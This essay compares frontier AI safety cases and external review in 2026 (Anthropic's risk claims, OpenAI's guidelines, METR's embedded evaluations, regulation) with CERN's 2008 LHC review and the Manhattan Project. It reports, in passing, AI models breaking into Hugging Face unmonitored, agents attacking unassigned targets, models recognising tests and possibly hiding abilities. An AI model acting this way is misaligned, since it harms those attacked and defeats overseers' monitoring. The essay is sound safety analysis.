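*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended that governments encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and that they consider using the cases to check compliance with future regulation. By late 2026 the largest developers had adopted safety cases to different degrees.

Anthropic has published one of the fullest arguments, in its August 2026 risk report. It divides the case about misalignment into eight claims, most of them with a verbal degree of confidence:

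| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong abilities that they conceal | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from misalignment the company knows about | Low |
| 3. Severe misalignment, unknown to the company, that affects all of a model's behaviour | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in some situations | Low |
| 5. Protections prevent catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Likely |
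| 6. Protections prevent catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 | Somewhat likely |
| 7. The company has considered the relevant ways that harm could happen | Sufficiently |
| 8. Risk that somebody deliberately made a model misaligned | Low |

OpenAI's public documents mostly concern how to write a safety case. In September 2026 OpenAI called such cases an "aspirational north star". A Chinese news report on its guidelines, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, says a case must cover how training avoids teaching bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI must start a plan for pausing all the affected training. This rule is sensible because a safety argument can fail after managers have approved it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes layers of protection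 for each stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and safeguards against misuse after release.

Since 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework has called for a review of a safety case before the company launches a model that reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds. That same year, the company's researchers tested whether models could evade oversight and reason about their own situation. The models did poorly. The researchers argued that a model that fails such tests almost certainly can't do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. This argument is clear and easy to check, but it would be hard to make for a model like Mythos 5.2, which usually suspects that it is being tested.

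### When one premise carries the argument

Several protections can depend on the same belief. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). That one wrong estimate removed two protections that seem separate, the model's limited ability and the monitoring of its actions.

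A set of accurate tests can also miss important failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for a long time, which gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. When a limited number of staff used it, they saw failures that the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then restored it on a limited basis after building new evaluations from those failures and adding monitoring that follows whole sequences of actions.

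The first search in Anthropic's investigation of its hacking incidents had a gap of this kind. Anthropic wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, so it relied on AI agents to pick out the transcripts that needed checking. The search missed some, and staff noticed this only while assembling material to share with METR.

The seventh claim in Anthropic's argument is the most important for the same reason. If the company has overlooked a route to catastrophe, the conclusion could be false even if every other claim is true. The Castle Bravo designers could have argued carefully for the bomb's expected yield and still been wrong about the equivalent claim, that they had considered every reaction that mattered.

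Anthropic does seem to adjust for doubts about its own reasoning. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the incidents. In terms of the formula, the company had learned that its argument was more likely to be flawed and raised the total accordingly.

### Stating how sure one is

Words such as "low" and "very unlikely" cover a wide range of probabilities. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the third and sixth claims imply a 0.4% chance that a model has severe hidden misalignment and that the protections would fail against it. That is more than 1,000 times Compton's threshold, though still compatible with an ordinary use of "low". The flawed-argument formula would make little difference to a claim of this size, because a 10% chance of a flaw, with a 1% chance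 of disaster if the argument is flawed, would add only 0.1 percentage points. The formula is a much stronger criticism of a company that claims a risk of one in a million.

Safety engineers have long disagreed about how to account for the chance that a safety claim is false. The most cautious approach, which Peter Bishop and colleagues worked out for software in 2011, assumes that disaster is certain if the claim is false. The total risk is then at most the claimed chance of disaster plus the chance that the claim is false. A developer who is 90% sure of a one-in-a-million claim can say only that the risk is at most about 10%. Promising a risk below one in a thousand takes more than 99.9% confidence in the claim, which no AI company has come close to justifying. This approach is usually too pessimistic, but it doesn't require anyone to guess how likely disaster is if the claim is false.

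Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, puts less emphasis on numbers. Anyone writing a safety case must look for *defeaters*, specific reasons why a claim might be false, and either answer each one or record it as a remaining doubt. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues applied the method to an argument about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. They found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, although trying to do so improved the argument. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway had shown in 2017 that methods for calculating confidence in such arguments can give implausible results.

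For AI, a list of the ways a safety argument could be wrong is probably more useful than a single percentage for the chance that it is. If a company writes "our tests would mislead us if the model recognised them", an outsider can ask what it did about that. Anthropic's risk report makes a start by listing its limitations, such as the possibility that models are hiding stronger abilities or recognise tests more often than the company believes.

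### Independent arguments and adversarial review

A second argument can reduce the chance that the whole case is flawed. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of failing, and they fail independently, both fail 1% of the time. In the imaginary AI safety case, this would cut the total risk from one in 1,000 to about one in 10,000. But if there is a 5% chance of a hidden problem that would defeat both arguments, such as a model that behaves well only in tests, they fail together about 5% of the time. A third argument with the same weakness would hardly help.

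The black-hole case suggests looking for arguments that would still hold if the main one failed. For AI, a natural approach is to assume that a model is misaligned and ask whether containment and monitoring would stop it anyway. Anthropic's sixth claim addresses this question, but "somewhat likely" is a much weaker assurance than the evidence from white dwarfs. Better containment would therefore strengthen the overall argument more than another reassuring alignment test.

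Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations and checking whether a theory correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. AI developers have plenty of smaller incidents to use for this second check. For example, a safety case that predicted almost no unauthorised access would have looked wrong by the autumn of 2026.

Their last suggestion is to split the experts into two teams, as the physicist Francesco Calogero had proposed for collider risks. A blue team assesses the risk as objectively as it can, a red team tries to show that the danger is real, and they criticise each other's work in several rounds. They thought such methods could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude, which seems optimistic for flaws that both teams would share. OpenAI's guidelines contain a version of the idea, in which a colleague from another team must look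 for holes in the safety case and write a dissent report with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond.

A critic of a safety argument needs to see the evidence behind it as well as the argument. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the report. Reviewers who see only a report can find a bad inference, but they cannot tell if a search missed some transcripts. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a closer arrangement, in which METR and three other organisations assess its models and safeguards on site.

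Internal critics also have to feel safe, because a dissent report is worth little if its author holds back. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals has made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI said that the three had broken rules on sensitive information, and denied dismissing them for raising concerns.

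### Does the formula prove too much?

No argument is certain to be sound, so a critic could use the formula against any safety claim, even that it's safe to drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody knows of a way for a falling pencil to destroy the world. They add that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, which means the two tiny risks cancel out.

The reply works for pencils, and it shows that the real disagreement is over the chance of disaster given a flaw. The total is nearly proportional to that chance, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest number to estimate. If the chance is one in a million for the imaginary AI safety case, the total falls from one in 1,000 to about one in a million. Critics and companies can both get almost any answer by choosing this number.

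But the number is roughly the risk a well-informed person would estimate without the safety argument, so it isn't arbitrary. For a collider, that person would still have good theoretical reasons to expect no disaster. For a frontier AI model, they would be left with the estimates of people like Hinton and Hubinger, who find the danger plausible, and a record of models that have escaped their test environments on a small scale. A single present-day model deserves a much lower figure than AI development as a whole, but a figure as low as one in a million would need its own argument.

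Ord and colleagues also apply the formula to their own argument. They imagine a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and that people should take a report's risk estimate of one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance that one in a million is the right estimate still raises the overall figure to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's.

Arguments that disaster is nearly certain can also be wrong, and allowing for that lowers the estimated risk. Suppose someone argues that superintelligent AI has a 99% chance of killing everyone. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10% chance of extinction if it is, the total risk is about 81%.

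## Who reviews: CERN's physicists and AI companies' own staff

Most of the people who judged the LHC's safety in 2008 worked for CERN, the laboratory that built it. AI companies also rely mostly on their own employees to judge the frontier models they hope to sell. Critics of both arrangements argue that people who want a project to go ahead tend to find reasons to allow it.

### How CERN made its 2008 review

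CERN's management asked for the review (Ellis and Alvarez-Gaumé, 2008, *The LHC is safe*). Ellis and colleagues were five physicists, four from CERN's own Theory Division and one, Igor Tkachev, from a nuclear research institute in Moscow. CERN's *The safety of the LHC* called the 2003 panel "a group of independent scientists", a description that would not have fitted Ellis and colleagues.

The review relied on a long paper in which Giddings and Mangano worked out what black holes would do to white dwarfs and neutron stars. Mangano also sat on the review panel, so he was reviewing an argument he had helped to write. Four of the six people who wrote the review or the paper were on CERN's staff. Giddings worked at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

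The Scientific Policy Committee, whose 20 members all came from outside CERN, then made a separate check for the Council, through which the member governments oversee the laboratory. According to the committee, five physicists read both documents: Fabio Zwirner, Bryan Webber, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Peter Braun-Munzinger and Gerard 't Hooft, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the theory of particle forces. CERN Courier reported that the full committee unanimously approved their conclusions before the Council met that June.

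"External" meant only that CERN didn't employ them. Braun-Munzinger, for instance, had led the construction of the main tracking chamber of ALICE, the LHC detector designed for the heavy-ion collisions that raised the worry about strangelets.

CERN released the review in June 2008 with a plain-language summary, nearly three months before the first beam and seventeen months before the first collisions. The journal received the version by Ellis and colleagues on 26 August and published it on 5 September, which left ten days for review. The announcement, *LHC switch-on fears are completely unfounded* (2008), appeared five days before the first beam.

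The public could therefore read the safety argument well before the danger could arise, but long after CERN's Council approved the LHC in 1994. By 2008 the machine was nearly ready, and a finding that it was unsafe would have wasted billions of Swiss francs and years of thousands of people's work. In June, CERN reported, its director-general, Robert Aymar, said that the laboratory had now "fulfilled every safety and environmental evaluation necessary". The review was probably the last item on a list of requirements, as his wording suggests.

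### The complaint that everyone wanted the machine to run

The complaint is older than the LHC review. In 2000 the Italian physicist Francesco Calogero wrote about the disaster scenarios at RHIC. He thought most of the experts he dealt with cared more about how their words would affect public relations than about complete objectivity. In a 2003 critique, Kent proposed that people agree on an acceptable level of risk in advance and that experts with no stake in the experiment take part in the debate. CERN's review did not state an acceptable level of risk, and the physicists who wrote it plainly had a stake.

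Richard Posner, an American federal judge, went further in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He thought particle physicists were too invested in their machines to make the final decision about them, and suggested a federal board that would review risky research and could forbid it. In a 2009 law article on the LHC, Eric Johnson asked what a judge should do when the only people who understand the physics are the people who want the experiment. CERN often said that about half the world's particle physicists used its facilities, so a court would have had trouble finding a neutral expert. Johnson argued that a judge who can't assess the physics can still assess the organisation. Judges often have to decide whether money, ambition or group loyalty might have biased someone's judgement.

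One reply is that nobody else could have done the job. A panel of lawyers and biologists could not have judged a calculation of how fast a black hole swallows a neutron star. Another is that a catastrophe would have killed CERN's physicists and their families too, and survival is a stronger interest than a career. That is a good reason to think they didn't knowingly take a serious risk. It is a weaker defence against wishful thinking, because someone who has half decided that a machine is safe doesn't feel that anyone's life is at stake.

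The better reply is that the argument was public, so physicists with no connection to CERN could check it, and some did. In August 2008 Rainer Plaga, a German astrophysicist, posted a paper describing a kind of black hole he thought the review had failed to rule out. Giddings and Mangano answered within weeks that his scenario was inconsistent. Kent had earlier faulted Dar and colleagues' claim that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, and Tegmark and Bostrom found the flaw in the Brookhaven limit on vacuum decay. None of these critics needed permission or confidential data.

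This seems a fairly strong defence of CERN, though it depends on volunteers, since nobody had a duty to spend months checking. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction came after RHIC had already run for five years. Critics who were still unsatisfied had no independent body to appeal to, because CERN exists by treaty and has immunity from national courts, and the Council that could have stopped the machine had paid for it.

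### How an AI company reviews its own model

At an AI company, the staff who run the evaluations start the review. Their results go into the system card and, at some companies, a risk report or safety case. Colleagues from other teams may challenge the draft before executives decide. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, management decides, and a board committee can hold back a release. Anthropic has a trust whose members own no stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors.

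In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA promised the US government a version of this structure. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company should have controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and an internal team that checks whether those controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator should also check them, and an independent committee of the board should receive everyone's reports and see that problems get fixed.

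The accord creates no legal duty. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves, and Basu (2026) summarized its terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The accord is still more specific than anything CERN had in 2008, since it separates the people who run the controls from the people who check them, whereas Mangano did both at CERN.

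AI companies also have a different kind of conflict of interest. A CERN theorist drew a public salary whether or not the machine ran, and nobody owned shares in the LHC. Many AI researchers own shares in their employer, which can lose customers if it delays a release. Karpf (2026) makes this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* about Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive proposed rules for the industry. Karpf accepts that commercial pressure can start a race to the bottom, but asks why the company winning the race should have so much say in how to prevent one.

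Internal review has some value because staff know the models best and do report bad news, as Anthropic did when it raised its own risk rating after the hacking incidents. But outsiders can't tell how often staff find a problem and then convince themselves it isn't one.

### What outside testers may see and publish

Until recently, outside testers mostly got a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release, for example by corrupting its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and testers can't assess those by testing the model alone. Finally, models may recognise when they are being tested. Apollo points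 out that testing a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is an evaluator that hopes to work inside companies, but its point about Hugging Face is hard to dispute.

METR has gone furthest in this direction, and its terms changed several times within a year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it ran a pilot assessment of the danger from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

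Under the next, narrower arrangement, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the company's risk report for their October review of Anthropic's case on misalignment. Anthropic could have removed any passage or stopped publication, but it did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had agreed to a much more ambitious arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work with access similar to employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) says the team's six members have desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company cannot veto their conclusions. It can still require them to leave out sensitive information.

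The first results show how important that last condition is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

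So the public got an uncensored review by people who had seen little evidence, and then a heavily censored one by people who had seen a great deal. The second is probably more reliable, but readers have to take more of it on trust. That matters more because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to put it together. A second team might have reached a different conclusion from the same material, which is when repeating an analysis is most useful.

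In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. A threshold is supposed to settle in advance when a company must do more, so this disagreement is important even though both sides called the risk low. The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it concerned.

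### Whether METR is independent enough

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* By its own account, METR has staff with strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such close ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. SE Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

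METR is funded by donations and says it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest. AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its research. Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the requirement on shares easily and the one on dependence mostly. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is a consulting firm that has a business partnership with Anthropic, so its independence looks more doubtful.

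The complaint about social ties resembles the one about CERN's outside panel. Both arise because few people can judge the work, and those people know one another. SE Gyges wrote in September, before METR had published its disagreement about the threshold or revealed how much Anthropic had redacted. Both actions are signs of METR's independence, though neither did Anthropic much harm. The complaint about authority has held up better than the one about social ties.

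The UK's AI Security Institute avoids some of these problems because it is a government body with no product to sell and no need for donations. It has published findings that were awkward for the companies, including how often Mythos 5.2 suspected it was being tested. But it gets early access to models only if the companies agree, and it can't order them to hold a model back.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

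Outside reviewers also need people inside the company to tell them where to look. A dispute at OpenAI in autumn 2026 showed how uncertain the rules for such conversations were.

News outlets had reported by 2 October that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) said that some of the sensitive information they allegedly shared might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and the company responded. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both accounts.

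OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also urges OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors work inside the company.

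The two accounts may overlap more than either side suggests. A researcher could break a confidentiality rule while trying to make the company safer, and the company could fire them for the breach and also be glad to lose a critic. Outsiders can't settle the question, because the evidence they would need is material that OpenAI considers sensitive. Either way, employees who don't know where briefing an evaluator ends and leaking begins are safest saying very little. A written rule about what staff may tell an evaluator, agreed before the evaluator arrives, would remove much of the doubt.

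A CERN physicist could dispute the laboratory's safety review more easily than an AI company's employee can dispute their employer's. The CERN review's argument used published theory and the ages of stars, so a critic could make the whole case without revealing anything that belonged to the laboratory.

### What the law requires

The European Union has the strictest rules. Its AI Act sets duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations has this risk. A company that puts such a model on the European market must evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The company must also reduce the serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act lets the company do the evaluation itself, but a voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply,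 calls for independent outside evaluators in most cases. The Act gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026, including by fining a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, appointing experts to examine a model, and demanding that the company restrict or withdraw it.

No US federal statute requires a frontier developer to let outsiders review a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to use any. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

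SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to authorities such as the attorney general, or to people in the company with the power to deal with it. It doesn't protect them for reporting the same danger to a private evaluator like METR, even though METR might understand it better than the attorney general would.

Amodei wants Congress to go much further. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which mainly called for slower progress, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier company admit a permanent team of evaluators. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

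His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), turns this into an outline for a law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a controlled pace for the whole frontier. Under this law, the government could block risky training. Anthropic has voluntarily taken first steps towards these rules.

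Unlike METR's team, which works at Anthropic's invitation, a bank supervisor works for a regulator, can demand documents, and stays even if the bank objects. Amodei's law could close that gap, so it partly answers Karpf's objection to leaving the industry in charge of itself. Anthropic would still gain if the rules happened to suit the company that was ahead when they took effect, which is a good reason for someone else to write the details.

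### Five points of comparison

| | CERN in 2008 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | Salaries and careers, but no shares | Many staff own shares; outside evaluators mostly don't |
| Access to evidence | Nearly all of it public | Staff see most, embedded evaluators a lot, the public little |
| Can outsiders repeat the analysis? | Yes, with enough physics | Partly for released models, hardly at all for internal evidence |
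| Publication before the decision | Before the first beam, but 14 years after approval | System cards usually at release; outside reviews often later |
| Power to stop | CERN's Council | Management and boards; the EU for models on its market |

Reviewers at AI companies have an advantage in access that the table understates. CERN's outside panel read two documents, which was enough to check an argument from physics but could not have revealed a fault in the machine. One such fault, a bad electrical connection, started the magnet accident of September 2008, which threatened nobody outside the tunnel. Many of the AI failures of 2026 were also ordinary faults, such as a wrong network setting or a gap in monitoring, and company staff who can inspect the systems are much more likely to find them. Testers can also experiment on the model itself, while CERN's reviewers could not try a collision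 before judging whether it was safe.

AI developers also have more reviewers with different employers, who review successive models. If METR misses something in one model, it or the UK AI Security Institute may catch it in the next, provided the mistake is survivable.

The great weakness is that few people can repeat the review. CERN could rely on a panel of insiders because anyone could redo their work. Anthropic has given better access to a few outsiders, but everyone else has to trust them. It argues for withholding some of the information because it would help malicious actors or competitors. This is reasonable, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could be dangerous. But redactions can also protect the company's commercial lead, and readers can't tell which purpose a redaction served. EconoTimes quotes Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who says that evaluators' expertise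 and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A partial remedy would be to let a second evaluator, or a government institute, see the unredacted evidence and say whether it reaches the same conclusion.

Publishing a review before the decision is harder for AI companies than it was for CERN, which had one start date and more than a year of unplanned delay. A review that takes four months will usually describe a model that the company has already used and perhaps replaced. An evaluator who is already working inside the company when training begins can at least warn it in time, even if the public reads about the warning later.

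The company's managers and board then decide whether to listen to METR. METR can publish its disagreement, but only the company can decide to stop training, unless a government acquires that power.

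## Deciding under pressure: Trinity, the LHC and the AI race

A company that could stop training may still feel that it must continue. AI executives say that rivals would overtake them if they stopped, and some of their staff compare the situation to the Manhattan Project, which began as a race against Germany. But that race was over before the Trinity test, and CERN was never in a comparable one.

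### The race against a German bomb

*When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) dates the height of American fear of a German bomb to the middle of 1942. That June, Compton wrote to Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research, that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the Americans expected to have any. A few weeks later, Oppenheimer took the train to tell Compton that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, so Compton first heard of that danger when he was most afraid that Germany would build the bomb first.

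Compton had no intelligence about the German work. He assumed that German physicists were as able as American ones and might have started sooner. The assumption was fair in 1942, though it also helped him argue for more effort on his own project.

The Germans made the opposite choice that year. They judged that a bomb would take an immense effort, more than they could spare during the war, and that nobody else was likely to manage it either. They kept a modest programme of reactor research, and at the end of the war Werner Heisenberg's group was still trying to complete a reactor at Haigerloch, in south-west Germany. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled in his memoirs that Heisenberg couldn't promise that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that Hitler disliked the thought of setting the Earth alight. Speer is not a reliable witness, and the effort a bomb required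 was reason enough to stop.

The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy at a German scientific publisher, had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, in part because Heisenberg's movements were too easy to follow for someone running a crash project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German atomic attack was unlikely, but wrote that "we cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". In February the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race, but by June he was speaking to them of the race in the past tense.

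In November 1944 the Allies captured documents in Strasbourg that led Samuel Goudsmit to conclude that Germany had no bomb and wouldn't have one soon. Goudsmit was the scientific head of the Alsos mission, which followed the advancing troops to find out what German physicists had done. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him as calling this evidence "irrefutable" years later, but according to Wellerstein he was less certain at the time and wanted further investigation. Groves wasn't convinced until the spring of 1945, when Allied troops had seized the German scientists and their materials.

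Groves was also being cautious when he assumed the worst about Germany, much as the theorists assumed the worst about nitrogen. But the chance that nitrogen might be more reactive than expected is a reason to wait, while the chance that a rival might be closer than expected is a reason to hurry. A project that assumes the worst about both has to decide which risk takes priority, because a general rule to be cautious supports both waiting and hurrying.

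### Carrying on without the race

One scientist, the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat of the British team, left Los Alamos when the German threat faded. He sailed for England on Christmas Eve 1944 and explained his reasons in a 1985 article, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reprints in part as *Rotblat Account*. He had joined to stop Hitler from using a bomb unopposed. In March 1944 he heard Groves say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing much of the fighting against Germany. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to leave.

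The laboratory's intelligence chief responded with a thick file of claims that Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. Rotblat showed that the file was mostly invented. The chief conceded that it was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving, so the one person who acted on the news about Germany couldn't discuss it with his colleagues.

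He had asked some of them earlier, and others after the war, why they stayed. Most often, they said they were curious to see whether the calculations would come true and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. A third group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no such scruples.

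Workload also seems to have affected whether scientists questioned the project. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) contrasts Los Alamos, which was working under time pressure, with the project's laboratory in Chicago, where the main problems were largely solved. Few people at Los Alamos asked whether they should go on. Richard Feynman, one of its young theorists, later told the BBC that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined. In Chicago, scientists held seminars on the future of atomic energy, even though the army had ordered them to meet only in twos and threes. In June 1945 seven of them signed the Franck Report, which urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. Chicago also had some unusually independent scientists, such as Leo Szilard, so the lighter workload doesn't fully explain the difference.

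The people in charge had never tied the bomb as closely to Germany as the scientists had. In May 1943, a committee discussing the first target favoured a Japanese fleet, partly because the Japanese would be less able than the Germans to learn from a bomb that failed to explode. In March 1945, Groves recorded that he and the under secretary of war had agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but "would not remove the necessity for going ahead". He also remarked that backing down at that point would ruin the reputation of everyone who had authorised the work.

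Germany surrendered on 8 May, ten weeks before Trinity. By the time of the test the project had a different deadline, because President Truman was about to meet Stalin at Potsdam and wanted to know whether the United States had a working bomb. The test went ahead on 16 July, the day before the conference opened, although the project's weather forecaster had warned of thunderstorms. Rain could have washed radioactive dust onto people living nearby, but Groves and Oppenheimer postponed the explosion by only an hour and a half. Haste therefore did add to a real danger at Trinity, the danger of fallout.

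No one appears to have asked for a delay because of atmospheric ignition. The project's leaders considered that question closed. They could have waited for someone to measure how readily nitrogen fuses, but no one did until the 1950s, and the war with Japan was killing thousands of people every week.

### A collider that could wait

CERN had competition too. Fermilab, near Chicago, was using an older collider, the Tevatron, to search for the Higgs boson, the particle that the LHC was built to find. If Fermilab had found it first, CERN would have lost some prestige, but nobody would have been in danger. No physicist argued that CERN had to switch on its collider quickly because a less careful laboratory might switch one on instead.

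After the magnets failed in September 2008, CERN spent more than a year on repairs. It then ran the LHC at about half its design energy for the first three years, because engineers didn't fully trust the connections between the magnets. The search at the Tevatron continued until that collider closed in September 2011.

CERN took this time to protect its equipment. The safety review was already finished, and its conclusion didn't change. Still, CERN accepted a year without data and three more at reduced energy, with thousands of people waiting and billions of francs invested. The delay is evidence that money already spent and staff eager to begin don't by themselves make it impossible for a large scientific project to wait. Having a rival, or at least believing there is one, can make waiting impossible.

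### What AI companies say about stopping alone

In February 2026 Stuart Russell said that the head of each main AI company "wants to disarm" but can't do so unilaterally, because competitors would take their place and investors would throw them out (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Several of these executives have since said much the same in public.

AI investors have a great deal at stake. Bove cites analysts who expected spending on AI equipment and buildings in the United States to exceed $600 billion in 2026. That is roughly 2% of the American economy, compared with about 0.4% for the Manhattan Project in its most expensive year.

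On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", warning that AI which automates AI research might advance faster than people can understand or control. They noted that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to back international work on methods and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace" such research. The signers wanted the option of slowing down. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had spoken to many of them, said they didn't want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Deseret News overstated the request when it described it as a call to slow down until humans can control AI.

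The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the first-day signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, and half of them worked at Anthropic. By the following week, more than 1,300 people had signed. At least a quarter signed anonymously, which suggests that some feared consequences even though their employers approved.

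Many added statements of their own. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competition by default rewards whoever moves fastest and accepts the most risk. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, called the situation a "deadly race" that no single participant is willing to leave. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, found the letter decent but too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once.

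The claim that nobody can stop alone is partly true. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, for two weeks at most, and remained one of the leading companies. Nolan reports that the US government made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks that summer, yet in September Karpf still described Anthropic as the company winning the race. A company can evidently survive a delay of a few weeks. Nobody has tried a year-long pause, which is closer to what CERN lost, and a company whose rivals kept going might well not recover from one.

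### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's reply

On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter and called for companies to slow down now. His reasons were that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and that in the Hugging Face incident a group of agents had attacked targets nobody had assigned to them. He feared that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek a deal that includes authoritarian states.

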